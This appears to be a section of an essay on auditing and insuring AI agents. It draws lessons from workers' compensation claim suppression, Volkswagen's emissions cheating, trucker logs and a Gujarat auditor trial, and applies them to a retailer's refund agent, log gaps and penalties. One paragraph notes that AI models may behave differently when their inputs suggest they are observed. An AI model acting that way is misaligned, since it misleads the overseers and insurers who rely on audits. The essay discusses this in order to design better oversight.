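*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 14,757 California employers whose rating had gone from better than average to worse than average with 226,177 whose rating hadn't. After adjusting for size and industry, it found that claims in the first group fell by 3% more in the first year and 8% more by the third. For injuries that kept people off work, the difference reached 11%. Claims also fell by 17% more at employers that had just received their first rating than at similar employers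 without one, but this result wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers concluded that the higher premiums had encouraged employers to make work safer, but they counted claims rather than injuries. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance*, had already asked whether such declines reflect real safety improvements or claim suppression. Employers could have produced some of the 11% difference by recording serious injuries as minor ones. That can't explain the 8%, because an injury recorded as minor still counts as a claim, but pressure on workers not to claim could explain it.

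Some employers do apply such pressure. The Institute for Work & Health (2021) reported a survey of 699 workers in British Columbia who said their work had injured them or made them ill. About 3.7% had lost at least two days of work but filed no claim because they feared trouble or their employer had pressured them. The figure was 13.0% on a broader measure that included any request or threat meant to stop workers from reporting lost time. Among employers that workers described as suppressing claims, 40.7% paid bonuses for avoiding accidents, compared with 6.4% of the others. This is a reason not to reward the retailer's staff for a low number of incidents, although it doesn't prove that bonuses cause suppression.

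The institute also reported a review of 1,043 claims for injuries that supposedly involved no time off work. Between 4.1% and 12.1% of the files contained signs that the worker had missed work. But most missing claims had more innocent causes. Among workers who had lost two or more days and didn't apply for benefits, 40.1% didn't know they were entitled to them or how to apply, while 14.3% mentioned pressure from their employer or colleagues. An insurer that finds gaps in the retailer's incident reports should consider confusion as well as fraud.

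Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognize a laboratory test and reduce emissions while it lasted. The test measurements were accurate but did not represent driving on the road, where some US models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and US regulators made it public in 2015. An operator could similarly give its agent stricter rules during an audit, which is one reason to examine records of ordinary work. AI models may also behave differently when their inputs suggest they are being observed, even if nobody intended this.

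US truck drivers used to log their hours on paper, and some wrote down fewer than they had worked. Since December 2017, regulators have required most drivers to use electronic devices connected to the engine, which record driving time automatically. But drivers still enter other work by hand, so one could log two hours of loading as rest. Drivers who can no longer hide extra hours might also hurry. Similarly, a retailer whose insurer monitors only whether employees approve refunds could press them to approve faster.

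### Using more than one measure

An insurer can make evidence harder to distort by pairing measures that gaming would push in different directions. It could compare escalations with the total value of large refunds, refusals with the share of harmless requests refused, and approvals with the time employees spend on each. If a retailer reduced escalations by raising the refund amount that triggers them, it would still have to explain the large refunds.

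But paired measures can both miss the same events. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a comparison of two injury record systems in six US states. Workers' compensation records missed more than 180,000 lost-time injuries, a government statistics system missed almost 340,000, and around 69,000 were in neither. Similarly, an unlogged refund in store credit would appear in neither the harness's log nor the payment company's list. The insurer should also track harm directly, such as through shoppers' complaints and the retailer's yearly losses on returned goods.

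### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most useful evidence about auditors comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which moved about half of the initial 473 factories to a new system for two years while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

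Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent engineers who checked the same factories found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

The old system had rules against this. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, less than the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

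In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them about $900 from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it the most.

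The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. For example, rechecks are a weak incentive if factories can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Some false reporting continued, and the results may not carry over to other industries. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, while an insurer can usually only raise the premium, refuse a claim or end the policy.

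Insurers could copy the design by paying auditors from a shared fund and assigning them to policyholders at random. Having the retailer's own insurer pay the auditor would be simpler, but after a loss it could bias the auditor against the retailer, because a finding that the retailer misreported might save the insurer $400,000.

The insurer could also have a second auditor recheck a random fifth of all audits. If a recheck always exposed misreporting, and nothing else did, deterring it in the $200,000 example would require a penalty above $1 million. If a recheck exposed it only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million. Log audits are in one respect easier to recheck than pollution readings, because pollution can change between visits, while a second auditor can examine exactly the same log if the insurer holds a checkpoint.

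### Honest reports and missing records

Critics often object that harsh penalties encourage companies to keep fewer records. Trout and colleagues warn that companies sometimes suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and say there are signs of this in cyber insurance. A retailer that expects a severe penalty for every logged mistake may decide not to log near misses, such as a wrong refund that an employee stopped.

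The objection is strongest when a company can choose what to log and pays as much for admitting a mistake as for hiding one. Suppose admitting 300 unapproved refunds would add $50,000 to the retailer's premium, and the insurer would discover a cover-up 20% of the time. The penalty for a discovered cover-up would have to exceed $250,000 for honesty to be cheaper. If the insurer halved the premium increase for companies that report promptly, a penalty above $125,000 would be enough. But the insurer shouldn't remove the increase, because the retailer would then have less reason to prevent unapproved refunds.

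Employees also need protection when they report mistakes, because they often notice them first. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites research in which 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at organizations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% at those with a good one. The comparison doesn't show that the climate caused the difference. Legal protection isn't enough. US rules forbid employers from punishing workers who report injuries, but *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* notes that many still have difficulty reporting them.

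Trout and colleagues suggest that the US government run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. Insurers could learn about common failures from it, but they couldn't use anonymous reports to price the retailer's policy. They would still need the retailer to report serious incidents under its own name.

Companies also have a reason to lose records if the penalty for missing ones is too low. If the 300 unapproved refunds would cost the retailer $50,000 and losing the log that shows them would cost $5,000, the retailer could save $45,000 by losing the log. To remove this incentive, an unexplained gap should cost at least as much as the violations it could hide. But applying that rule to every gap would be unfair, because an honest company can have an hour-long storage fault.

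A policy could allow a small amount of missing log time if the retailer reports the fault promptly and another party's records cover the same period. The insurer should also check whether gaps coincide with incidents. If 1% of the hours in a log are missing at random, the chance that three unrelated incidents all fall within the gaps is one in a million.

The policy also has to specify which fields the retailer must log. Otherwise, a penalty for losing refund amounts would apply only to companies that had recorded them, and the safest choice would be not to record them.
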